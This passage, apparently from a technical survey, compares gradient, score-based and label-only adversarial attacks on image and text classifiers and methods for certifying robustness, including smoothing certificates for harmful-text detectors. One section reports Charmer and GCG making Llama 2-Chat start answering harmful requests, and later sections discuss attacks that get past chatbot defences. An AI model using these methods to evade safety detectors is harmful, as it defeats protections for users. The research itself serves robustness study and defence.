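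Gradient-based attacks can also stop too early. FAB and APGD (a version of PGD that sets its own step sizes) stop after a preset number of steps, and the usual setting ended many runs while they were still improving. The number of steps needed varied from image to image. PWCF has a better stopping rule. It can take about ten times as long as APGD on the fixed-budget form, but it was usually faster than FAB on the minimum-distance form.

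A gradient-based attack still did much better on these images than a search without gradients. Square Attack randomly changes square patches of the image and keeps the changes that help, using only the network's scores. On the same network, with an L2 budget of 4.7, it left accuracy at 63.1%, compared with 42.4% for the gradient-based APGD, so it missed adversarial examples for at least a fifth of the test images.

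Studies of gradient attacks, like those of text attacks, often compare methods run with different settings and numbers of calls to the network. *AttackBench* (2024) compares gradient attacks under the same limit on forward and backward passes and measures how close each comes to the best solution. It also reports programming errors that kept many attacks from finding better solutions or from running at all.

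### Why gradients are less reliable on text

An image attack can take arbitrarily small steps, and the gradient is accurate over short distances. But a word swap jumps from one point in the embedding space to another, with no permitted text in between.

Suppose $t$ runs from 0 at the original word to 1 at its substitute, and the margin is $1-0.6t+0.5t^2$ for swap A and $1-0.2t-t^2$ for swap B. The gradient at $t=0$ gives an estimated fall in the margin of 0.6 for A and 0.2 for B. The actual falls are 0.1 and 1.2, so the gradient ranks A first although only B changes the classifier's prediction. The estimate is much more accurate over a short step. At $t=0.01$, the estimated fall for A is 0.006 and the actual fall is 0.00595.

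An early attack that used gradients on text was HotFlip, by Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2018), in *HotFlip*. Their main target was a classifier that reads individual characters. Its input has one number for each combination of position and character, equal to 1 if the character is at that position and 0 otherwise. Replacing character $a$ with $b$ at position $i$ lowers one of these numbers from 1 to 0 and raises another from 0 to 1. The estimated change in the loss $J$ is therefore

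$$\Delta J\approx\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(b)}}-\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(a)}}.$$

One forward and one backward pass give this estimate for every possible replacement. A 200-character text with a 70-character alphabet has 13,800 of them.

HotFlip uses a beam search to combine replacements. It recomputes the gradient for each partly altered text, adds up the estimates and keeps the texts with the highest totals. With a beam width of ten and five replacements, this takes about 50 forward passes and 50 backward passes. Measuring every replacement directly would take about 690,000 forward passes.

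On news articles, HotFlip could change up to 10% of the characters, using a beam search that kept ten candidate texts at a time. On more than 90% of the texts, it made the classifier give a wrong answer with at least 90% confidence. In one case, changing "mood" to "mooP" switched the classifier's label from world news to science and technology. A greedy version that kept only one text at a time was less effective, especially at producing high-confidence errors.

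HotFlip did far worse on words than on characters. Ebrahimi and colleagues required each substitute to be close to the original word in the embedding and to have the same part of speech, and they excluded common function words. Under these rules, HotFlip found only 41 adversarial examples with one or two swaps, for 2% of the film-review sentences that the classifier had got right. The strict rules probably explain much of this, but inaccurate gradient estimates may also have caused HotFlip to miss some successful swaps. Testing the few permitted swaps directly would have shown whether it missed any.

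### Character changes without gradients

In *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024) present Charmer, an attack that changes characters and needs only the classifier's scores. They measure distance by the number of characters inserted, deleted or replaced. Most language models read tokens (words or pieces of words), and a typing error can change how a word splits into tokens. HotFlip's formula doesn't cover this because it assumes the classifier reads characters.

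Charmer repeats these steps until the prediction changes or it reaches its limit, usually ten edits:

1. Put a space at each position in turn, including the gaps between characters, and measure the loss. If the position already holds a space, delete it.
2. Keep the 20 positions where this raises the loss most.
3. Try every character in the alphabet at these positions, as well as deletion, and keep the text with the highest loss.

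Charmer ranks the positions again after every edit, as the pseudo-dynamic-programming attack does after every swap. In SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, a text has about 214 positions on average and the alphabet has 55 characters. One round takes about 214 queries to rank the positions and 1,120 to try the edits at the positions it keeps. Trying every edit at every position would take about 12,000 queries. A faster version that keeps only one position needs about 270 queries per round.

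Charmer fooled BERT on every SST-2 sentence that BERT had classified correctly, with an average of 1.47 edits. A single edit was enough for 64% of them, so those sentences have a robust radius of 0 under these rules. The gradient-based attack TextGrad succeeded on 94% and changed an average of 21.6 characters. Counting characters favours Charmer, because TextGrad replaces whole tokens, which changes several characters at a time.

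A fairer test uses gradients to choose among the same character edits. Abad Rocamora and colleagues give each candidate text a weight and feed BERT the weighted average of the texts' embeddings. They adjust the weights by gradient steps, using a projection to keep them non-negative and summing to 1, then pick the text with the largest weight. Each cell below gives the success rate, the average number of edits and the average time.

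| Texts | Gradient version | Charmer |
|---|---|---|
| AG-News articles | 86.9%; 7.33; 8.2 s | 98.5%; 3.68; 8.7 s |
| MNLI sentence pairs | 99.1%; 2.11; 0.9 s | 100%; 1.14; 1.5 s |
| QNLI question–answer pairs | 81.2%; 3.46; 5.2 s | 97.7%; 1.94; 9.2 s |
| RTE sentence pairs | 72.6%; 1.53; 0.7 s | 97.0%; 1.55; 2.5 s |
| SST-2 film reviews | 97.5%; 2.68; 1.1 s | 100%; 1.47; 1.3 s |

The gradient version was always faster, but on four of the five datasets it needed nearly twice as many edits. On the fifth, RTE, the averages are almost equal, probably because the gradient version failed on the harder texts, which its average leaves out. Its main weakness is the last step, which takes the text with the largest weight from a blend of several texts. The blend may fool BERT, but it corresponds to no real text, and the chosen text may not fool BERT alone.

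Charmer also worked against a larger language model, Llama 2-Chat 7B, which Abad Rocamora and colleagues used as a classifier. Across three datasets, Charmer's fast version succeeded on 94% to 97% of texts, with averages of 1.7 to 2.6 edits.

As with word swaps, the restrictions on the attacker can determine whether an attack succeeds. A defence that maps similar spellings to the same code limited Charmer's success rate on SST-2 to 1% when the attacker could alter only lowercase English letters and had to follow four other restrictions. Without the lowercase rule, the success rate was 98%.

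### When the attacker sees only labels

Among attacks on images that use only the classifier's labels, some make many small random changes to estimate the direction in which the boundary between classes is nearest. *TtBA* (2025) estimates the direction perpendicular to the boundary and combines it with the current attack direction. Others search among images in which every pixel value moves up or down by the same amount. They reverse the change to a group of pixels and keep the reversal if it brings the boundary closer.

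DPAttack, which Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present in *Gradient Structure Estimation under Label-Only Oracles via Spectral Sensitivity*, is a gradient-based attack. The "DP" appears to come from the attack's two parts, Dynamic Decision-Making and Pattern-Driven Optimization. It doesn't stand for dynamic programming.

The first part chooses a starting pattern of increases and decreases in pixel values. It splits the image into small blocks, measures how strongly each frequency varies across the blocks, and generates noise with the same profile. Networks tend to be most sensitive at the frequencies that vary most in ordinary images. The starting pattern caused a wrong prediction at an average L-infinity distance of 0.078, compared with 0.354 for the simpler start used by an earlier attack, ADBA.

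The second part refines the pattern by reversing whole runs of neighbouring values that point the same way. It therefore searches over roughly 6,000 to 20,000 runs, depending on the block size, instead of about 150,000 values.

Liu and colleagues tested the attacks against a standard network, ResNet-50, using 200 ImageNet photographs and an L-infinity limit of 0.05. The table gives the share of photographs on which each attack succeeded.

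| Attack | Method | 50 queries | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSJA | Estimates the boundary's direction | 6.0% | 15.0% | 20.5% | 20.5% |
| TtBA | Estimates the boundary's direction | 0% | 7.5% | 19.0% | 32.5% |
| RayS | Reverses fixed groups of pixels | 16.5% | 25.0% | 70.5% | 89.5% |
| ADBA | Reverses fixed groups, compared in pairs | 22.5% | 49.5% | 87.5% | 93.5% |
| DPAttack | Reverses groups that follow the starting pattern | 55.0% | 66.0% | 92.0% | 97.5% |

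DPAttack's advantage is largest when few queries are allowed. The version in the table uses about 15 queries to choose a block size. With a block size fixed in advance, DPAttack succeeded on 37% of the photographs within ten queries. Within 5,000 queries, RayS, ADBA and DPAttack succeeded on every photograph, while TtBA succeeded on 67.5%.

The L-infinity distance suits this kind of search, because changing every pixel by 0.05 counts the same as changing one pixel by that amount. Liu and colleagues report that DPAttack also leads under L2. Its lead is small against a network with adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data. With 1,000 queries, it succeeded on 48.5% of the photographs, compared with 45.0% for ADBA.

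DPAttack also worked on four commercial image-labelling services. With the same limit of 0.05, it succeeded on 75% to 100% of the photographs and used about 20 queries on average. ADBA succeeded on 33% to 83%.

These results use a fixed budget, so a successful attack shows only that the radius is at most 0.05. *Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision-based Attacks* (2026) instead looks for the smallest change, using an evolutionary search that repeatedly samples new changes around the best ones so far. Across several networks, its attack found smaller changes on average than the others it was compared with, and on ImageNet it ran more than three times as fast as any of them.

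Label-only attacks on text also include both searches and methods that estimate gradients. *PivotAttack* (2026) compares such attacks under limited query budgets. *LBA* (2026) also tests under low budgets and uses the same method to produce the starting text for every label-only attack, so that none gains an advantage from a better one.

### Access, cost and failure

| | Gradient attack | Search using scores | Search using labels |
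|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Weights | Scores | Predicted class |
| Cost | One forward and one backward pass estimate every change | One query for each change tested | Often several queries per direction, to locate the boundary |
| Upper bound | Tighter on images, looser on text | Tighter on text, looser on images | Depends heavily on the number of queries |
| Typical failure | The gradient points the wrong way or is near zero | The search discards a partial change it needs later | The queries run out far from the nearest example |

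Misleading gradients don't affect a score-based search, because it measures how each change affects the classifier's scores. If the search finds closer adversarial examples than a gradient attack does, the gradient attack has a problem, which a different loss, more steps or a new starting point may fix. AutoAttack, a widely used set of image attacks, includes the score-based Square Attack partly for this reason, although Square Attack is weaker than the gradient-based APGD on most images.

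Charmer keeps only one text after each edit, so it can miss a pair of edits that work only together, as can the pseudo-dynamic-programming attack. A gradient-based attack may also miss such a pair. For example, if a unit in the network outputs zero until the attacker has swapped two particular words, its gradient at the original text is zero with respect to both words. The noisy scores and gradients of randomised classifiers make both search and gradient-based attacks less reliable.

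The best upper bound for an input is the smallest one any attack has produced. When Liang and colleagues combined the results of APGD and PWCF with both losses, accuracy under an L2 budget of 4.7 was 40.5%, compared with 42.4% for the best single attack.

### Combining gradients with search

HotFlip is a hybrid that uses gradients to choose candidate changes and a search to combine them. This works best when the attacker has the weights and there are far more possible changes than the attacker can test. If any of 30,000 tokens can go at any of 20 positions, there are about 600,000 single swaps. The attacker can rank them all with one gradient, then run the network on the top 100. These runs correct many of the gradient's errors. In the earlier example, swap B would rank above A if both were among the 100.

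With five synonyms per word, a 20-word text has 100 possible single-word swaps. Testing them all takes little time and gives their exact effects, so gradients add almost nothing. Gradients are more useful on a 215-word review, which has 1,075 swaps to test at every step.

A well-designed search can still outperform a hybrid attack. Abad Rocamora and colleagues compared Charmer with GCG, a 2023 hybrid that uses gradients to shortlist token swaps and then tests a sample of them. The aim was to make chatbots begin to answer 50 harmful requests that they should refuse. On Llama 2-Chat 7B, Charmer succeeded on 94% of the requests in an average of 342 seconds, and GCG on 86% in 948 seconds. Charmer changed 28 characters on average and GCG 77, though GCG isn't designed to keep its changes small.

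Attackers who see only labels can still use gradients by computing them on their own network and testing the resulting changes on the target. Liu and colleagues describe this as efficient but much less effective when the two networks have different designs or when the images differ from those the attacker's network was trained on.

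## How can a region be proved free of adversarial examples?

Testing every permitted input is practical only for short texts and small changes, so most proofs must cover a region without listing the inputs in it. One approach is to calculate how low the margin could fall anywhere in the region. Another is to randomise the classifier to limit how much a small change to the input can affect its average output.

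### Pushing bounds through the network

Bound propagation starts with a set that contains every permitted input and calculates a range of possible values for each unit, one layer at a time. The simplest version works as follows:

1. Give each input value a lower and an upper limit.
2. For each weighted sum in the next layer, find the lowest possible total by combining positive weights with lower limits and negative weights with upper limits. The opposite choice gives the highest total.
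3. Apply the activation function to both limits. ReLU, for example, turns a range of −1 to 2 into a range of 0 to 2.
4. Continue to the last layer and calculate the lowest possible margin. If it is above zero, the region contains no adversarial examples.

The method is sound because each range includes every value the unit can take. But the ranges also allow combinations of values that no single input can produce, and this makes the final bound too low.

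A network with one input and one ReLU unit is enough to show the problem. Suppose the input $x$ can be anything from −1 to 1, and the margin is

$$m(x)=0.3+\max(0,x)-0.5x.$$

The margin is lowest at $x=0$, where it is 0.3, so every permitted input is safe. Bound propagation adds the lowest value of each term, which is 0.3 for the constant, 0 for the ReLU unit and −0.5 for the last term. The sum is −0.2, so the proof fails. No single input produces all these values, because the ReLU unit outputs 0 only if $x$ is zero or negative and the last term reaches −0.5 only at $x=1$, where the real margin is 0.8.

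Linear bounds can reduce this slack because they preserve how each unit depends on the input. For any slope $\lambda$ from 0 to 1, $\max(0,x)$ is at least $\lambda x$ when $x$ is between −1 and 1, so the margin is at least $0.3+(\lambda-0.5)x$. With a slope of 0, the lowest value of this bound is still −0.2, but with a slope of 0.5 it is 0.3, the margin's true minimum. In a network with thousands of units, usually no choice of slopes removes all the slack, and loose ranges in early layers make the lines in later layers fit less well.

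Linear bounds also suit attacks that change a few pixels. To find the lowest value of a linear function when up to $k$ pixels can change, the verifier calculates the most that each pixel could lower it and subtracts the $k$ largest amounts.

A proof also depends on the program that carries it out. Deng and colleagues found that the existing program auto_LiRPA reported some images as safe even though other tools had found adversarial examples for them. The mathematics was sound, but the program assumed that every input value lay between 0 and 1, and some networks used a different scale.

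### Networks with a known sensitivity

A network can also be designed so that a certificate takes almost no extra work. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, describe networks designed to have a known Lipschitz constant $L$, the same kind of limit on how fast scores can change that Wu and colleagues use in their grid search. If $L_p$ distance measures the changes to both the input and the scores, the certified radius is

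$$C(X)=\frac{m(X)}{L\,2^{1/q}},\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1.$$

The certified radius is the margin divided by $\sqrt2\,L$ for L2 and by $2L$ for L-infinity. With $L=1$ and a margin of 0.7, the radius is 0.49 for L2 or 0.35 for L-infinity. Certifying an input requires running the network only once, because only the margin depends on the input.

Most standard layers have a Lipschitz constant, but attention layers, which language models rely on, do not. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a limit for the whole network that is usually far too high. For example, ten layers that can each double a change give a limit of 1,024, even if no input causes the full doubling in every layer. Designers therefore usually restrict each layer to a constant of 1, which keeps the product at 1, and train the network to produce large margins.

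The certificate can still be much smaller than the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Suppose a classifier has two classes and the difference between their scores can change by at most 1 per unit of distance. If the difference falls by only 0.5 per unit on the way to the nearest adversarial example, the certificate is half the true distance. Brau and colleagues also describe classifiers whose score equals the distance to the boundary between classes, which makes the certificate exact.

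### Splitting the region

Branch and bound divides a region into smaller parts when the bound for the whole region is too loose. In the ReLU example, it could treat negative and positive values of $x$ separately. The margin is $0.3-0.5x$ for negative $x$ and $0.3+0.5x$ for positive $x$, so it never falls below 0.3.

FocusBranch, the program by Deng and colleagues, does this for few-pixel changes, but it splits the region by which pixels change. Each subproblem has a focus set of pixels and a level $l$. If the attacker can change $k$ pixels, the subproblem covers all changes that alter at most $k-l$ pixels outside the focus set.

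Suppose an image has eight pixels and the attacker can change four. The linear lower bound on the margin is 0.80 for the original image, and these are the largest amounts by which each pixel could lower it:

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest fall | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

Changing pixels 2, 4, 5 and 6 could lower the bound by 0.90, to −0.10, so the bound doesn't prove the region safe. The subproblem with focus set {1, 3, 7, 8} and level 2 allows at most two changes outside the set. The worst choice, pixels 2 and 4 outside the set and pixels 1 and 7 inside it, lowers the bound by 0.73, to 0.07, so this part of the region is safe. The real program also recalculates the ranges of the hidden units for each subproblem, which tightens the bound further.

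If the bound for a subproblem isn't above zero, FocusBranch splits it in one of two ways:

- **The focus set has more than $l$ pixels.** The program replaces it with smaller sets chosen so that every group of $l$ pixels from the original set is in at least one of them. For {1, 3, 7, 8} at level 2, the sets {1, 3, 7}, {1, 3, 8} and {3, 7, 8} are enough, whereas checking every pair would take six subproblems.
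- **The focus set has exactly $l$ pixels.** The program adds one more pixel to the set and raises the level by one. It creates a subproblem like this for each remaining pixel.

When the focus set has $k$ pixels and the level is also $k$, only those pixels can change, and the subproblem can't be split further. FocusBranch passes any such subproblem it can't prove safe to a mixed-integer programming solver, which either proves it safe or returns an adversarial example. FocusBranch therefore decides every case, given an exact solver and enough time. It needed the solver for only 7.4% of the images it proved safe.

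Most of the saving comes from proving subproblems safe at a low level, where few of the changed pixels are fixed. In a 28 × 28 image, a subproblem that fixes two of five changed pixels covers about 79 million sets of five. FocusBranch decides where to start by testing a sample of subproblems to estimate how often the bound proves them safe and how long each takes. It then uses dynamic programming to choose the sizes of the smaller focus sets that should minimise the total time.

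Deng and colleagues tested 13 networks that classify handwritten digits, clothing or small colour photographs. The networks had between 384 and 34,688 neurons, with a time limit of 30 minutes per image, or an hour for the largest network. They first ran attacks and excluded images with a known adversarial example within the pixel budget. FocusBranch proved the prediction safe in 952 of the remaining 954 cases for three changed pixels, 839 of 849 for four, 641 of 740 for five and 367 of 646 for six. They tested the largest network and the colour-photograph network with only three changed pixels, because the bounds for these two networks were already loose.

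At five pixels, the strongest earlier verifier proved 375 of the same 740 cases. Part of FocusBranch's advantage comes from checking many subproblems at once on graphics processors. Deng and colleagues repeated the hardest tests on a single processor, checking one subproblem at a time. FocusBranch still proved more cases than the earlier verifier on fully connected networks (292 to 197), but fewer on convolutional networks (140 to 155).

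These networks are tiny compared with BERT, and Deng and colleagues leave language models to future work.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing can certify much larger models because it needs only their outputs. It makes random alterations to an input and averages the model's answers over the altered copies. If $p(z\mid x)$ is the probability of producing copy $z$ from input $x$, and $f(z)$ is the model's output for that copy, the smoothed output is

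$$g(x)=\sum_z f(z)\,p(z\mid x).$$

For a detector of harmful text, $f(z)$ might be 1 if the detector flags the copy and 0 if it doesn't. The smoothed detector flags $x$ if $g(x)$ is at least a threshold $\tau$.

An attacker who changes a few words also changes the probability of each copy, but by an amount that depends only on the method of alteration. We can therefore calculate the lowest value that $g$ could have after the attack without knowing how the model works. The certificate applies to the smoothed detector, not to the original detector run once on the unaltered text.

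### The certificate as a knapsack problem

*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* expresses this calculation as a knapsack problem. Each altered text is an item whose weight is its probability given the original input and whose value is its probability given the attacked input. The knapsack holds the texts that the detector flags. Their total weight is the smoothed output for the original input, and the certificate requires the lowest total value compatible with that weight.

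Suppose there are only four altered texts:

| Altered text | Probability before the attack | Probability after the attack | After ÷ before |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.67 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.4 | 4 |

If the smoothed detector flags the original input with probability 0.7, the worst case is that the flagged texts are A and B, which have the lowest ratios. Their total probability after the attack is 0.3, which is below the threshold of 0.5, so the certificate fails. If the probability before the attack is 0.9, the worst case is that the flagged texts are A, B and C. Their total probability after the attack is 0.6, so the smoothed detector is certain to flag the attacked input.

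Taking the texts in order of their ratios gives the exact answer if the detector can score an altered text anywhere between 0 and 1, because the last text can then be counted in part. This is the fractional knapsack problem. If the detector can only flag a text or not, the problem is a 0-1 knapsack, and dynamic programming can give a tighter answer.

Let $p_i$ and $q_i$ be the probabilities of text $i$ before and after the attack. Let $D[i,w]$ be the lowest probability after the attack for any selection from the first $i$ texts whose total probability before the attack is exactly $w$. The table starts with $D[0,0]=0$ and treats every other total as impossible. Each text is then either left out or included:

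$$D[i,w]=\min\{\,D[i-1,w],\ \ D[i-1,\,w-p_i]+q_i\,\}.$$

In practice, the smoothed output comes from a sample, so all that is known is that it is probably at least some value. The certificate therefore uses the lowest entry in the last row whose total $w$ is at least that value. For the four texts, the results are:

| Probability before the attack | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
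| Last row of the table, exact total | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 0-1 guarantee, at least this total | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Fractional guarantee | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

At 0.8, the fractional method flags A, B and half of C, which guarantees only 0.45. Dynamic programming doesn't allow the detector to flag half a text, so the detector must flag at least A, B and C, or A, B and D, and the guarantee rises to 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5, only dynamic programming gives a certificate.

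This table is far too large for real language models, since a 20-token text with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens has about $10^{94}$ altered versions. All the certified radii in the paper therefore come from the fractional method, which can group together all texts that have the same ratio. This probably weakens the guarantee only slightly, because the two methods' guarantees differ by at most the attacked probability of the one text that the fractional method splits.

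### Certified radii for harmful-text detectors

The grouping is simplest when the alterations hide tokens. Suppose each token has a probability $\beta$ of being replaced by a mask, and an attacker changes $d$ tokens. With probability $\beta^d$, the masks hide all the changed tokens, and the copy looks the same as it would have without the attack. In every other case, the certificate has to assume the worst. If the smoothed detector flags the original with probability $p_A$, then after the attack it flags the text with probability at least

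$$p_A-(1-\beta^d).$$

The main tests used $\beta=0.1$ and a threshold of 0.000046, so the smoothed detector flags a text if it would flag at least 46 in a million altered copies. To certify one changed token, it must flag just over 90% of the copies of the original text, and it must flag about 99% for two changes, 99.9% for three and 99.995% for four. It can't certify five changes, because $0.1^5$ is 0.00001, which is below the threshold.

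The paper tested 50 requests from AdvBench, a collection of harmful prompts. The detectors were language models instructed to identify harmful text, and another step tried to repair each altered copy before the detector judged it. The table gives the average certified radius for three kinds of alteration, measured in changed tokens for masking and token replacement and in changed characters for character replacement.

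| Alteration | GPT-4o | Llama 3 8B | Llama 2 7B | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | 2.00 | 1.82 | 1.92 | 1.00 |
| Token replacement | 2.02 | 1.54 | 1.86 | 1.02 |
| Character replacement | 3.84 | 3.16 | 3.24 | 2.25 |

In theory, random replacement gives a certificate at least as large as masking for the same $p_A$, provided $\beta$ isn't extremely close to 1. Replacing tokens is equivalent to masking them, filling the gaps at random and sometimes replacing a few more tokens. The steps after masking only remove information about what the attacker changed. But the difference is small with a vocabulary this large, and masking did better for Llama 3. This can happen because the detector may flag fewer copies when the altered tokens are random words.

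The results depend heavily on the very low threshold. Raising it to 0.1 or 0.5 reduced the average radius to zero in the six configurations the paper examined. At $\beta=0.1$, masking hides a changed token in only 10% of copies, so the masking certificate can't guarantee a flagging rate above 10% after even one token changes.

A low threshold also means the smoothed detector has to check many copies of a text. If it would flag exactly 46 in a million copies of an attacked text, it has to check about 22,000 on average before it flags one. If it checks only 100, it will almost always miss the text, even though the certificate is correct. The low threshold also makes false alarms more likely. The paper chose it using harmless prompts but doesn't independently estimate how often the detector would flag other harmless text.

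The certificates are also statistical, because each relies on a lower limit for $p_A$ estimated from a million altered copies of the request, with 99% confidence. This confidence applies to each request separately, so if the sampling errors are independent, the chance that all 50 limits are correct could be as low as about 60%.

A separate test covered text added to the end of a request. It left the first ten tokens unaltered, added padding after the request and altered the rest, padding included, with $\beta=0.25$. For the Llama 3 detector, the average certified radius was 6.57 tokens with masking and 6.41 with token replacement. These radii apply to changes within the altered part of the text, but they don't guarantee robustness to an added passage of any particular length.

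With $\beta=1$, the certified radius in this test is infinite, because the alterations remove everything after the unaltered beginning. Nothing the attacker adds can then affect the detector, but the detector also misses additions that change what the request means.

### A limit set by meaning

A robust radius for harmful text shouldn't be arbitrarily large, because enough changes will make the text harmless. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* defines $K$ as the fewest tokens whose information must be removed to make a request harmless. If a request is harmful only because it combines a particular action with a particular target, $K$ is 2. A detector that always judges the meaning correctly must change its answer once both are removed, so its robust radius is at most $K-1$, or 1 in this case.

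The researchers estimated $K$ by hand for each of the 50 requests, which gave an average limit of 2.12 tokens. GPT-4o's certified radius of 2.02 is therefore close to the most that a detector with perfect judgement could achieve. A detector that kept flagging requests after they became harmless could have a larger certified radius, but those flags would be false alarms.

Smoothing also limits $p_A$, because random alterations sometimes remove all the harmful information. If this happens with probability $\beta^K$, $p_A$ can't exceed $1-\beta^K$. For $K=2$ and $\beta=0.1$, the maximum is 99%, slightly below the value required to certify two changes with masking, so the largest possible certificate is again one token.

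The paper tests how the limits change with length by repeating each request up to five times, with Llama 3 as the detector. The table shows the average results for $\beta=0.25$.

| Copies of the request | Certified, masking | Certified, token replacement | Limit from smoothing | Limit from meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.44 | 1.06 | 2.10 | 2.12 |
| 2 | 4.20 | 3.26 | 4.54 | 5.24 |
| 3 | 5.90 | 5.34 | 6.16 | 8.36 |
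| 5 | 6.84 | 6.62 | 7.96 | 14.60 |

For token replacement, the limit from smoothing stays within about 1.3 tokens of the certified radius, while the limit from meaning grows much faster. The paper attributes this gap to random alterations that remove important information. For masking, however, the threshold alone limits the radius to 7, because $0.25^8$ is about 0.000015. A better detector could not raise that maximum, however long the text is.

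### Synonyms, free text and images

Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *CluCERT*, use smoothing to certify language models against word changes such as synonym swaps. In their example, changing "thoughtful" to "polite" in a comment about an airline turns a model's judgement from positive to mixed. Their method has four steps:

1. A language model shortens the text to a fixed number of important words.
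2. The program replaces a random selection of these words with synonyms, and repeats this many times.
3. It groups the altered texts by meaning and keeps only the largest group.
4. A language model classifies the remaining texts, and the most common answer wins.

If the shortened text has $n$ words and $s$ of them stay unaltered, the chance that at least one of $d$ changed words stays visible is

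$$\Delta_d=1-\binom{n-d}{s}\Big/\binom{n}{s}.$$

With two classes, the method certifies a prediction against $d$ changes if the probability of the winning class is above $0.5+\gamma\Delta_d$. The factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, measures how stable the classification is when the program replaces words.

The choice of $\gamma$ can greatly affect how many changes the method certifies. Suppose the shortened text has ten words, three stay unaltered and the winning class has a probability of 0.9. With $\gamma=1$, the method certifies one change, which requires a probability above 0.8. With $\gamma=0.5$, it certifies three, which requires a probability above 0.854. A value below 1 is valid only if it holds for every change the attacker could make, and measuring stability on a sample of texts wouldn't establish that.

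Wang and colleagues report that their method certifies larger radii with less computation than earlier methods, in tests that include mathematical word problems and defences against harmful requests. But their argument has several gaps. They assume that an altered word no longer depends on the attacker's choice, whereas a synonym of the attacker's word may differ from a synonym of the original. Keeping only the largest group can also magnify changes in the vote, because the discarded texts no longer count. Finally, the radius applies to the shortened text, and changing one word of the full text might lead the language model to select several different words.

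A certificate for a model that writes free text needs a judge to sort the model's answers into classes, such as safe and unsafe, because the model doesn't choose from a fixed list. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* describes this approach but focuses on detectors, because useful certificates for a model's full output may be hard to obtain.

The approach could also apply to vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Here the random alteration can be Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, added separately to each pixel value. If $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, an answer that the judge calls safe with probability $p_A$ has this probability after a change of L2 size $d$, at worst:

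$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-d/\sigma\big).$$

With a threshold of one half, the certified radius is $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. For $\sigma=0.25$ and $p_A=0.99$, this is 0.58. A change of that size, spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour photograph, would alter each value by less than half a brightness step out of 255. The noise has a standard deviation of about 64 steps, so the model has to handle very noisy images for even this small radius to be certified. The certificate covers only changes to the image. If the attacker can also reword the question, the smoothing has to alter both the image and the question.

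### How far apart proofs and attacks are

Deng and colleagues ran attacks and proofs on the same images, so the results can be compared directly. The share of images that the network classifies correctly and that have no known adversarial example is an upper bound on robust accuracy, and the share that FocusBranch proved safe is a lower bound. Each row of the table covers 100 images.

| Network | Pixels changed | No adversarial example known | Proved safe | Ratio |
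|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 384 neurons | 5 | 73 | 70 | 1.04 |
| Digits, 384 neurons | 6 | 61 | 49 | 1.2 |
| Digits, 1,000 neurons | 4 | 82 | 81 | 1.01 |
| Digits, 1,000 neurons | 5 | 68 | 47 | 1.4 |
| Digits, 1,000 neurons | 6 | 59 | 13 | 4.5 |
| Clothing, 4,504 neurons | 4 | 60 | 54 | 1.1 |
| Clothing, 4,504 neurons | 5 | 54 | 32 | 1.7 |
| Clothing, 4,504 neurons | 6 | 47 | 4 | 11.8 |

The smallest network was trained specifically to resist few-pixel changes, which makes its predictions easier to prove safe. For the other two, the bounds on robust accuracy almost meet when four pixels can change but are far apart at six, where the clothing network's robust accuracy could be anywhere from 4% to 47%.

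For individual images, the gap can close. Deng and colleagues show examples in which FocusBranch proved a prediction safe for every change to $k$ pixels and the mixed-integer solver found an adversarial example that changes $k+1$ pixels, so the robust radius is exactly $k$.

The gap is often wider for text. La Malfa and colleagues' average upper bounds in embedding distance were roughly 3 to 30 times their lower bounds. A rough ratio is hard to calculate for language models with randomised defences. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* also tested an attack on complete defended systems. It defeated almost all the fixed defences, but the randomised ones still refused 62% to 88% of harmful requests. The attack could add 20 tokens, about three times the certified radius of 6.41 for added text. But the attack results measure whether a chatbot refuses a request, while the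 certificate applies to a detector's average output, so they aren't upper and lower bounds on the same radius.

The paper argues that these defences are probably much less robust to 20 added tokens than the attack results suggest. A passage of that length can turn a harmful request into a harmless one, so a good detector should change its answer. Randomness makes such a passage harder to find but doesn't remove it.

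### Weak attack or loose proof?

The most direct way to explain a gap is to improve one side and see whether it shrinks. At five pixels, the earlier verifier proved 9 of the 68 undecided images safe for the 1,000-neuron digit network, and FocusBranch proved 47. At least 38 of the 59 images that the earlier verifier could not prove safe were therefore robust, so even a stronger attack could not have found adversarial examples for them.

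More computing power can similarly increase the number of images proved safe. On another digit network with 1,000 neurons, FocusBranch proved 61 of 70 images safe at five pixels with four graphics processors, but only 15 with a single processor and no parallel work. Every failure in the main tests was a timeout, so the failures don't indicate that adversarial examples exist.

Bound propagation also offers a quick test for a single image. The verifier can change the $k$ most damaging pixels to their worst values to get a permitted input where the linear bound is lowest. If the network misclassifies this input, the attack missed an adversarial example. If the bound there is below zero but the network's real margin is well above zero, the bound is loose at that point, though an adversarial example might still exist elsewhere. In the ReLU example, this test gives $x=1$, where the bound is −0.2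 and the real margin is 0.8.

Researchers can check the attack by running it on inputs that have a known adversarial example within the budget. When Liang and colleagues did this for image attacks, one attack failed on 13% of the photographs under one distance measure. If an attack often fails on such inputs, its failures on undecided inputs are little evidence that those inputs have no adversarial examples.

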